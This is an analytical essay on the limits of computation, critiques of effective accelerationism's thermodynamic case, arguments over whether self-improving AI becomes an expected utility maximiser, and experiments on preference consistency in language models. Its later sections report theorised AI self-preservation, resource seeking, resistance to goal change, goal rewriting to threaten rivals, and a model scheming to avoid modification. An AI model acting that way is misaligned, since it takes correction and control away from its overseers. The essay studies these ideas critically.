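Physics sets limits to computation. Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This heat was a problem for Dyson's scheme for eternal life. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a one-watt computer could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. The limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it.

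In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation*, Lloyd (2000) asked how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if the laws of physics were the only limit. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* distinct states a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. A kilogram converted entirely into energy yields about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If the machine fills one litre, it can store about 10³¹ bits. It would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun, and nobody knows how to build or control it.

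Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A one-kilogram computer that matched it would need about 114 more doublings to reach Lloyd's limit, which would take about 150 years at sixteen months per doubling. This agrees with Kurzweil's remark in 2001 that physical limits would become an issue within a couple of centuries. The estimate assumes that progress continues at the same pace, which is the point in dispute. Modis expects computing power to stop growing at least 25 powers of ten short of such figures, mainly because people will no longer want more, just as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators.

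Even "an optimal level of computation" depends on the objective, as the courier's best route did. By Lloyd's calculation, squeezing the same kilogram into a smaller space lets its parts exchange signals faster but reduces the amount of information it can store. Some problems suit a fast machine with a small memory, while others need a vast memory.

Lloyd's limit does not determine that objective. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a computer running at the limit could serve almost any goal. Kurzweil hopes that the intelligence filling the universe will be continuous with human civilisation and share the best human traits, but growth curves for computing power do not measure those traits. In 2005 he called the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian and warned that it would also make people more able to act on their destructive inclinations. In his 2024 book he says that life on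 Earth will be profoundly better by 2045 if people meet the ethical and political challenges, and that human survival is in doubt if they fail.

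## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and advocates developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Kurzweil extrapolates from the history of technology, whereas some founders of e/acc argue from physics that a single thermodynamic principle drives the growth of life, intelligence and markets. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) is the main statement of this view. It is a list of points on the blog of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, whose pseudonym is Beff Jezos. The argument runs roughly as follows.

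1. Matter rearranges itself to capture free energy, which is energy that can do work, and to turn it into entropy. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this.
2. Evolution is a special case, because replication creates more things that consume free energy.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, since it helps living things find resources.
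4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Varied, competing groups find and use resources better than central planners do.
6. We should therefore speed the process up towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

The first five steps are claims about how the world is, and the sixth is a claim about what people should do. Like the philosopher Nick Land, Jezos sees capitalism as intelligence. He expects intelligence to leave biological bodies behind to reach the stars.

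In the first step of the argument, matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the end of the notes civilisation is turning free energy into "utility". Entropy and utility are different things. A burning oil well, for example, turns free energy into entropy very quickly without being useful to anyone.

### The physics behind the first step

The laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards, yet a ball that has rolled to a stop never starts rolling again by itself. As it slows down, it warms the table slightly, and the reverse would require countless atoms in the table to push it in the same direction at once. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how unlikely such a reversal is. In words, a sequence of events is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor that grows exponentially with the heat it releases. In symbols,

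*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = exp(*Q*/*kT*),

where *Q* is the heat released into surroundings at temperature *T*, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A molecular event that releases 3*kT* of heat is about 20 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball that weighs 170 grams and starts at two metres a second releases about 8 × 10¹⁹ *kT*, so nobody will ever see it happen backwards. The relation holds even while an outside force, called the drive, does work on the system, provided that the drive also runs backwards in the reversed case.

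Crooks compared a process with its own reverse, but a forecast has to compare two different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did this for matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while a drive acts on it. Jeremy England is the physicist whose idea of "dissipative adaptation" Jezos cites. For two possible outcomes A and B of the same starting state, their result has the form

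ln(*P*(A)/*P*(B)) = *C* + *R* + *D* − *S*.

Each letter on the right stands for A's value minus B's.

- *C* is closeness to equilibrium. It favours the outcome whose microscopic arrangements are nearer to what they would be if the system were left alone at a constant temperature.
- *R* is ease of reversal, the logarithm of the probability of returning to the start in the same amount of time. It favours the outcome that is more likely to revert, which sounds odd, but a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions.
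- *D* is average dissipation, the work that the drive does on the way to the outcome and that the system does not store as free energy, in units of *kT*.
- *S* is the spread of dissipation. It is zero if every path to an outcome dissipates the same amount, and it grows when some paths dissipate much less than others.

Only *D* resembles the principle in the notes. If A dissipates 5*kT* more than B on average and the other terms are equal, A is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as B. But if A is also about 3,000 times less likely than B to revert, *R* is −8 and the total is −3, which makes B about 20 times as likely as A.

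The spread in dissipation can matter just as much. Suppose that every path to A dissipates 5*kT*, while half the paths to B dissipate 10*kT* and half dissipate nothing. The averages are equal, but if *C* and *R* are zero, A is about 74 times as likely. Perunov and colleagues had already noted in the 2014 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* that maximising average dissipation alone does not predict the likely outcome. In the published version, they call the idea that driven systems simply move towards more dissipation "too simple to be true in general".

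Their simplest example shows when the idea works. A particle sits between two identical neighbouring states, and a drive repeatedly lowers both the barrier on the left and the energy of the left-hand state. The particle is then more likely to jump left, and it releases heat when it does. Perunov and colleagues arranged the drive so that a jump back is equally hard from either side. This makes *R* zero, so dissipation alone determines the outcome.

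The formula also does not favour systems for burning energy indefinitely. Once a system has settled into a steady state, the average and the spread of its dissipation cancel exactly, however much energy flows through it. Only the dissipation that brought the system to that state counts, and the system can lose its ability to absorb energy in the process. For example, a loud note can make a wine glass vibrate until it shatters, and the fragments no longer respond to the note.

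Simulations give dissipative adaptation some support. In an exchange with England, Brian Miller describes one in which particles were joined by springs that formed and broke at random. The particles tended to settle into arrangements that resonated with the driving force. Miller objects that these systems release the energy almost at once, whereas a living cell has to store it. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". Jezos nevertheless presents it as the established explanation of how life began.

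### A tree, two planets and the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post by a critic of e/acc, applies the formula to real cases. The first is a tree in a sealed plot of soil that lets in only sunlight and lets out only heat. The leaves turn some of the light into sugar, but the tree eventually burns the sugar, so nearly all the light ends up as heat. If the tree were dead, the light would warm the soil instead, so dissipation hardly distinguishes the two outcomes. Closeness to equilibrium favours the dead tree, since organic matter rots when nothing repairs it. If the plot starts with only a seed, ease of reversal also favours the seed rotting, because a grown tree is even less likely to turn back into a seed than a rotten seed is to recover. If absorbing sunlight were all that mattered, fresh asphalt would do better than a forest, because it reflects less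 light.

A defender can say that the plot is too small, because life succeeds by spreading, so the next comparison is between the whole Earth and Mercury. Mercury's radius is 0.38 times Earth's, but each square metre receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight, depending on where Mercury is in its orbit. In total, Mercury receives between about two thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight as Earth. It has no life, yet it turns nearly all the light it absorbs into heat. Earth produces more entropy from each unit of energy because it sends the heat back into space at a lower temperature, but it is cooler mainly because it is further from the Sun.

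Mercury shows that a large flow of energy is not enough to produce life, but it does not refute the formula, which compares two outcomes of one starting state, not two planets with different histories. Predicting whether a planet will develop life would require working out the formula's other terms, which depend on the details of the planet's chemistry. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the chance of reversal exactly requires the rate of every possible transition, and that with this information "we may as well run a fully detailed microscopic simulation". They avoid some of the problem by considering only typical paths, but nobody can do even this calculation for a planet, let alone for an economy with and without a particular regulation.

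The theorem does not apply to the universe as a whole. Its derivation assumes a drive that supplies useful energy from outside, as the Sun does for Earth, and as far as anyone knows the universe has none. The ordinary second law still applies, so the universe uses up its free energy and approaches equilibrium, a cold and lifeless end state.

Even if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, life would be a poor candidate. Black holes hold far more entropy than stars, gas and planets, and a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. Dropping a kilogram of sugar into a black hole ten times as massive as the Sun creates more than 10²⁰ times as much entropy as digesting the sugar.

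### What Kolchinsky's result removes

The second step, from thermodynamics to replication, resembles an earlier result of England's. In 2013 he derived a lower limit on the entropy that a replicator produces when it copies itself:

entropy produced ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*).

Here *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, *δ* is the rate at which each one turns back into the exact ingredients that made it, and entropy is in units of Boltzmann's constant. Readers usually take the formula to mean that anything that multiplies fast and lasts long must dissipate a lot of energy. Even if that were right, it would only set a minimum on the energy dissipated, and a minimum does not favour replicators that dissipate more. If two bacteria grow equally fast, the one that needs less food has the advantage when food is short.

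Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such relationship can exist. Suppose a molecule X helps to turn an ingredient A into another X, so that one X and one A become two X's. In the exact reverse, two X's meet and one of them turns back into A. The rate of such meetings grows with the square of the number of X's, so X's do not decay at the fixed rate per molecule that England's formula requires. Single X's could instead turn back into A by themselves, but if that were the main way X's disappeared, thermodynamics would require that most new X's also formed without an existing X, and X would not really be a replicator.

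Real replicators usually decay into waste rather than back into their ingredients. A dead bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen. Its decay is a separate process from its replication, and no general law links the rates of the two. England had assumed that replicators always revert to their ingredients more slowly than they break down into waste, which would let him use the breakdown rate in place of the reversion rate. Kolchinsky points out that this assumption can fail. Under some conditions, the RNA replicator in England's example can revert at about a minute per molecular unit, while its breakdown into waste takes about four years per unit.

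Even where the assumption holds, the limit can be too low to be useful. The gut bacterium *E. coli* dies at a rate of about 0.0005 per generation, so by the formula it must produce at least 7.6 units of entropy each time it divides. England estimates that it produces 330 billion. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, produces about 20 units, so the limit rules out nothing a biologist would have considered.

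Kolchinsky's argument leaves most of England's physics intact. He accepts the Crooks relation and a general inequality that England derived from it: the average entropy produced in going from one state to another is at least the logarithm of the ratio of the forward probability to the backward one. His argument doesn't undermine the four-term formula either. Perunov and colleagues apply that formula to two competing populations of replicators, and in their model copying reverses only when two replicators meet, as Kolchinsky says it must. Among outcomes that are equally likely to revert, the most likely are those in which the faster-growing population dominates, and these have also produced the most entropy. But Perunov and colleagues point out that we could have predicted the winner from the growth rates alone.

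Thermodynamics can still set limits on evolution. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives a different minimum for the energy that replicators dissipate in a constantly diluted mixture. Kolchinsky rejects only the universal link between dissipation and the rates at which living things multiply and die.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Jezos bases the fifth step on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much the inherited part of fitness varies between individuals. Jezos applies the theorem to companies and states, and concludes that regulation slows progress because it makes them more alike.

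Suppose that half the firms in an industry grow by 10 per cent a year and half by 30 per cent, and that these rates stay fixed. The average growth rate starts at 20 per cent and, by Fisher's theorem, rises at first by one percentage point a year as the faster firms become a larger share of the industry. As they take over, the variance shrinks and the average levels off at 30 per cent, the best rate among the original firms. The theorem does not show whether a firm could grow by 40 per cent, or guarantee that anyone will found one.

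More variance is not always an improvement either. If every firm grows by 30 per cent a year, replacing half of them with firms that grow by 10 per cent creates variance but cuts average growth to 20 per cent. The average then rises by a point a year, but it never exceeds the original 30 per cent. Variety helps when some of the new variants are better than the best existing ones.

Average fitness can fall while selection works normally. In a meadow of short plants, a tall one gets more light by shading its neighbours, so tall plants spread. When every plant is tall, none gets more light than before, and all use more energy to grow longer stems. Fisher's theorem covers only the direct effect of selection while the environment stays the same, and each plant's environment includes the other plants. Firms that compete through advertising can likewise all spend more without any of them gaining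 sales.

The theorem also fits badly with the idea of a perfect end state. If everyone in a population has reached maximum fitness, there is no variance in fitness, so by Jezos's own reasoning the population can no longer adapt. He seems to see the problem, since he calls keeping civilisation in a "static equilibrium" a recipe for catastrophic failure. He also predicts that competition between independent online states would settle on "several viable models" rather than a single best one. Yet he writes of speeding up adaptation towards its "asymptotic limit", without saying what quantity approaches a limit or why the limit would be the same everywhere.

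His better argument for competition, which doesn't depend on physics or Fisher, is that regulators work with simplified models and incomplete information, and a mistake at the top of a hierarchy affects everyone below. These are serious reasons to let people experiment, but they are weaker when one experiment could harm everybody, because competition can weed out a failed firm only if the rest of the economy survives the failure.

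### From what nature favours to what people should do

Even if nature does favour civilisations that capture more energy, concluding that people should follow this tendency requires the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume questioned. Jezos takes this step when he calls the tendency the "will of the universe" and says that e/acc aims to follow it. A reader's comment under the notes imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that nature also favoured high infant mortality, and that people did not accept it.

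The same post raises the problem that if people can choose to slow technology down, the thermodynamic bias is too weak to determine the outcome by itself. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane, by contrast, cannot choose whether to follow gravity. Jezos can reply that choices affect the speed of progress but not its direction, because adaptive societies outperform static ones in the long run. This reply requires an adaptive rival. If a world government restricted a technology everywhere, it would have no competitor on Earth, so the reply would depend on competition from elsewhere in the universe.

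The best reply in the notes rests on the value of life and intelligence rather than the will of the universe. Jezos calls life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that we should seek to maintain. Life needs free energy, and most free energy lies beyond the solar system. A civilisation that stops growing gives up those resources and may be unable to cope when its circumstances change. Anyone who values life and intelligence therefore has a reason to want civilisation to grow and spread. Hume's objection does not apply to this argument because its value premise is explicit. The argument also relies on very little physics, since nobody disputes that living things use free energy.

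But if the aim is to preserve life and intelligence, speed is good only when it makes their survival more likely. Someone with the same values as Jezos could want to delay a technology that had a real chance of killing everyone, since the free energy of distant stars will still be there a century later. Choosing between speed and delay requires an estimate of the dangers of each, and none of the four terms in the formula provides one.

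Jezos does address one danger, that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings. He says there is no need to worry about such "zombie" intelligences because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. He gives no evidence for this, and the formula contains no term for consciousness. A machine that made only paperclips would have the same average dissipation as a civilisation of happy people if it absorbed as much starlight and released as much heat.

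## The argument that self-improving AI becomes a perfect rational agent

Jezos relied on physics and competition to push intelligence towards its limit. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite its own program would move towards a limit by itself. Such machines might begin as neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, but each would remove the inconsistencies that waste its resources. Omohundro argued that they would all converge on one design, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. This agent is an expected utility maximiser, where "utility" means the score it gives an outcome.

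### How to lose three dollars

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, a second dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three dollars poorer, and it would make the same trades again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

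An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources even if nobody cheats it. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so he burns fuel driving in a circle. Inconsistent beliefs can be just as wasteful. An agent that thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely, and that a dry day is also 60 per cent likely, will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whether or not it rains.

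Evolution removes such faults only when animals encounter situations that expose them. Omohundro remembers a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper for a month, presumably because none of its ancestors had ever encountered a bumper. A self-improving machine could instead search its own program for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro says in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 lecture, that the machine has an incentive to remove every one of them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

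The machine would also rebalance its parts. If a little more memory would add more expected utility than the processors it displaced, the machine should make the exchange, and keep doing so until both contribute equally at the margin. Omohundro expected nearly all such machines to seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and new ideas, whatever their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he calls these tendencies drives and says they will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The drives largely match Bostrom's later list of convergent means, and Nick Land also built on them.

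Omohundro expected this end state but did not think it would be good by default, so he wanted people to choose the machines' goals carefully. He warned that the first three drives might produce a machine that behaves like "an obsessive paranoid sociopath", even if its only goal was to win at chess.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Omohundro's rational agent comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Its four axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

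- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

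An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities come from the agent's preferences. For example, a woman might prefer a beach holiday to a hiking trip and a hiking trip to staying at home. If the beach has a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, we can find the utility of hiking by offering her a gamble between the beach and home, and raising the chance of the beach until she is indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed hiking trip. If this happens at 70 per cent, hiking has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

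People often violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. Many would take a million dollars for certain over a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10 per cent chance of five million over an 11 per cent chance of one million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, and *u*₁ and *u*₅ are the utilities of winning one and five million, the first choice implies that 0.11*u*₁ is greater than 0.10*u*₅ and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utilities fit both choices.

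The theorem connects four axioms with a way of assigning numbers. It contains nothing about losses, so it does not show that the people in the Allais paradox will lose money. Omohundro therefore needed a further argument that an agent is worse off if it breaks any of the axioms.

### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves this further step, although writers on AI safety had claimed for about fifteen years that several did. Some of the theorems they cite are not about losses. The betting arguments, such as the one about rain, restrict what an agent believes but not what it prefers. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that lose something for nothing, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

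Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But its preferences permitted these swaps without requiring them, so it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to accept the egg alone. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences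 if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer. The rule protects it from every money pump that exploits incompleteness.

Such an agent behaves differently from a maximiser. It will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone if it gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album, but it might accept if it had the album all along. A maximiser that assigned utilities only to eggs, albums and dollars would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

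Thornley says that Omohundro overlooked completeness and therefore mistook the absence of cycles in an agent's preferences for a full ranking. A critic in the discussion under the post responds with a short theorem: if an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the proof. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, as the critic acknowledges. The theorem also proves much less than Omohundro claimed, since it only rules out cycles. They end up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mostly about what should be called a "coherence theorem".

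The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences does work when the aim is only to predict how a machine will behave, though he does not defend this at length. He attacks continuity instead. Suppose an AI regards some disaster as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of the disaster, a 0.1 per cent risk, or any other risk of it, however small. This violates continuity and may be expensive, but the AI gets something it wants for each penny, so there is no guaranteed loss and therefore no money pump. Bales adds that mathematicians have models of agents that lack continuity, and even models of agents that lack both continuity and completeness, but he worries that these models may predict very little.

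Neither objection justifies the circular preferences of the agent that paid three dollars for nothing. Omohundro's argument against such preferences is sound, but it does not show that all rational agents must maximise expected utility.

### When a fault is not worth fixing

Many successful organisations have circular preferences. Bales gives the example of a company board that votes by majority. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority votes, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the circular preferences or because voting has other advantages.

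Immunity to money pumps is worth little if nobody knows that a machine's preferences are inconsistent or nobody can offer trades that exploit this. It also doesn't stop fraud, threats or a rival who understands the stock market better, and the effort that goes into consistency could go into learning about the stock market. A machine with circular preferences may even have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could remove the circle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original machine considers a change for the worse.

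Bales concludes that AI systems probably won't become fully immune to exploitation. He also doubts that they will improve mainly by rewriting themselves, and thinks human engineers, markets that favour capable systems, and AI tools that help train the next system will matter more. He accepts that these influences may push AI towards consistent choices, especially in common situations and where someone is likely to exploit a mistake.

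Omohundro's own proviso about expense supports much the same conclusion. If a fault will cost a machine five dollars over its lifetime, and finding and fixing it would cost eight, the machine should leave it alone. A machine that reasons like this stops improving when the next repair costs more than it saves, and nothing guarantees that it will be close to perfect consistency by then.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

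The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that knowing only that an AI maximises expected utility may tell us nothing about what it will do. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that merely twitches on the ground. If the utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, the creature maximises expected utility by twitching.

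An agent that seems to be the victim of a money pump can be explained in the same way. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If its favourite changes from bananas to carrots to apples between trades, it gets what it wants each time. Similarly, an airline doesn't exploit a tourist by charging her to fly to Paris and again to fly home.

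Grace replies that an agent isn't consistent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. The program may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it actually contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weights them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change if it can notice this.

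Grace expects such changes to produce a more consistent version of the same agent. An agent that couldn't decide whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen might settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of twitches. Shah's argument shows that consistency rules out no behaviour, but Grace answers that consistency can still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

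This seems right for systems that have something like preferences inside them, though Grace admits it is unclear when a system does. She also doesn't conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, because the pressure to become consistent may be weak. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still fall for the Allais paradox. Language models provide some evidence, and researchers have begun to measure whether more capable ones behave more consistently. But *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* raises the possibility that a model that schemes to prevent changes to itself is only imitating human predictions about AI.

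To predict what a maximiser will do, we need to know something about its goal. A machine that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time, would probably seek more computers and try to keep running for a long time. A machine whose goal is to win one game this afternoon might not. Both satisfy the four axioms, so we can't predict this difference from the theorem alone.

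### Perfect agents can disagree

Omohundro accepted that self-improving machines would still have different goals. A perfectly rational altruist would use its resources to promote world peace, while an equally rational miser would use them to make money. He expected machines to protect their utility functions from change, because a machine with the goal of winning at chess would win fewer games if it lost that goal.

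He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a machine might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals to deter attacks, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take this much further, arguing that AIs in fierce competition might all rewrite their goals to bargain and threaten more effectively, and might end up with nearly the same utility function. If so, there could be a single end state after all. But the argument requires rivals that can see at least part of each other's goals, and a singleton, which has no serious rivals, would have little reason to change its own. A goal that helps an AI bargain also need not be good for anyone else.

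Perfect agents can also differ in their beliefs, even if they have the same goal and start with the same evidence. The best-known mathematical ideal of a rational agent is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown world. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives a program *n* bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and drops the programs that its observations contradict. These starting weights are its prior, the beliefs it has before any evidence, and they favour simple worlds. But a program's length depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose, so two versions of AIXI that use different languages can have different beliefs.

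The choice of programming language can change which action the agent takes. In a small example, an agent opens one of two doors each day for 100 days. The left door always gives a reward of 1. In world G the right door always gives 2, but in world H opening it even once ends all rewards for good. If the program for G is 10 bits shorter than the program for H in the chosen language, the agent treats G as 1,024 times as likely as H. It expects a total of about 199.8 from always opening the right door and 100 from always opening the left, so it opens the right. In another language, the program for H is 10 bits shorter. The agent then expects only about 0.2 from the right door, so it opens the left.

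More experience will not correct the second agent, because the left door gives the same reward in both worlds and so provides no evidence about which one the agent is in. The second agent gets half the available reward if it is in G, and the first agent gets nothing if it is in H. Yet each has made the best choice given its own prior, and expected utility theory does not single out one prior as correct.

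### The best program for a real machine

No computer could run AIXI, because AIXI must consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works can face an impossible amount of calculation. Suppose it has 10 possible actions at each step and might then see any of 10 results. Each step can go 100 ways, so 30 steps can go 10⁶⁰ ways. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at its physical limit, would still take about 59 years to perform one operation for each. For 40 steps it would take about 6 × 10²¹ years.

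A good planner can skip much of this work, because many different sequences lead to the same situation. But computer scientists know of no shortcut that works for every planning problem, and most expect none exists. An agent also can't avoid the difficulty by acting as if it maximised expected utility without doing the calculation. Bales reports an argument by van Rooij and colleagues that an agent that always acted this way would somehow have solved the same intractable problem.

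An agent can make exact calculation possible by simplifying its picture of the world, as a courier does by comparing only two routes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) argues that expected utility theory therefore suits only AI systems with narrow uses, in "small worlds". This conclusion is too strong if the theory only has to describe a machine roughly. Bales points out that a machine might approximate a maximiser using methods quick enough to run, in which case the theory would still predict much of its behaviour.

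Bounded optimality is a standard of perfection that a physical machine can meet. A program is bounded optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better on average in the same environment, counting time spent calculating. Suppose a courier's computer can run either of two programs. One takes 10 minutes to find the fastest route, which takes 50 minutes to drive. The other takes a second to find a route that takes 55 minutes. The quick program is better because the parcel arrives almost five minutes sooner. On a computer ten times as fast, the exact program is better because it finds the route in one minute and the parcel arrives after 51 minutes.

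A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best for a given objective and environment. But a self-improving machine might never find it, because even 1,000 bits of memory can hold any one of about 10³⁰¹ different programs, far too many to test one by one. A different program might also become the best each time the machine acquired a faster computer or moved to a new environment.

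## Experiments on whether more capable AI models optimise more consistently

Omohundro expected machines to become more consistent as they improved themselves. Since 2025, researchers have tested the related prediction that more capable language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more consistent than less capable ones. The experiments do not involve machines that rewrite their own programs, so they provide evidence more about his conclusion than about his reasoning.

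A model is consistent in its preferences if its choices fit a single ranking. It is consistent in its actions if it does roughly the same thing each time it attempts a given task, and in its aims if it pursues the same goal for weeks or months. A model can have one kind of consistency without the others, just as a beginner at chess may want to win every game but still play a different move each time she reaches the same position.

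### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

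They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. A model does not always give the same answer, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², instead of a single number. The predicted probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. No utilities fit strongly circular preferences, because A would need a higher mean than B, B a higher mean than C, and C a higher mean than A.

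Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences were also rarer in more capable models. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random.

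Other tests more directly measured the behaviour described by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

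These results support Omohundro's conclusion, although a perfect optimiser would name its best option every time. They also fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because the more consistent models did not always have better values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Changing the question

Even the best models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference that the question gives no other way to express, and count it as a 50–50 preference. They support this by showing that the fitted utilities predict choices much better with the correction. But it means that a model which ignores the options and always answers "A" counts as indifferent rather than inconsistent. A forced choice also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because a model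 can't answer that it prefers neither the egg nor the album.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions altered the rankings. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions inside long software documents. The rankings stayed very similar, but Mazeika and colleagues report these checks only for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

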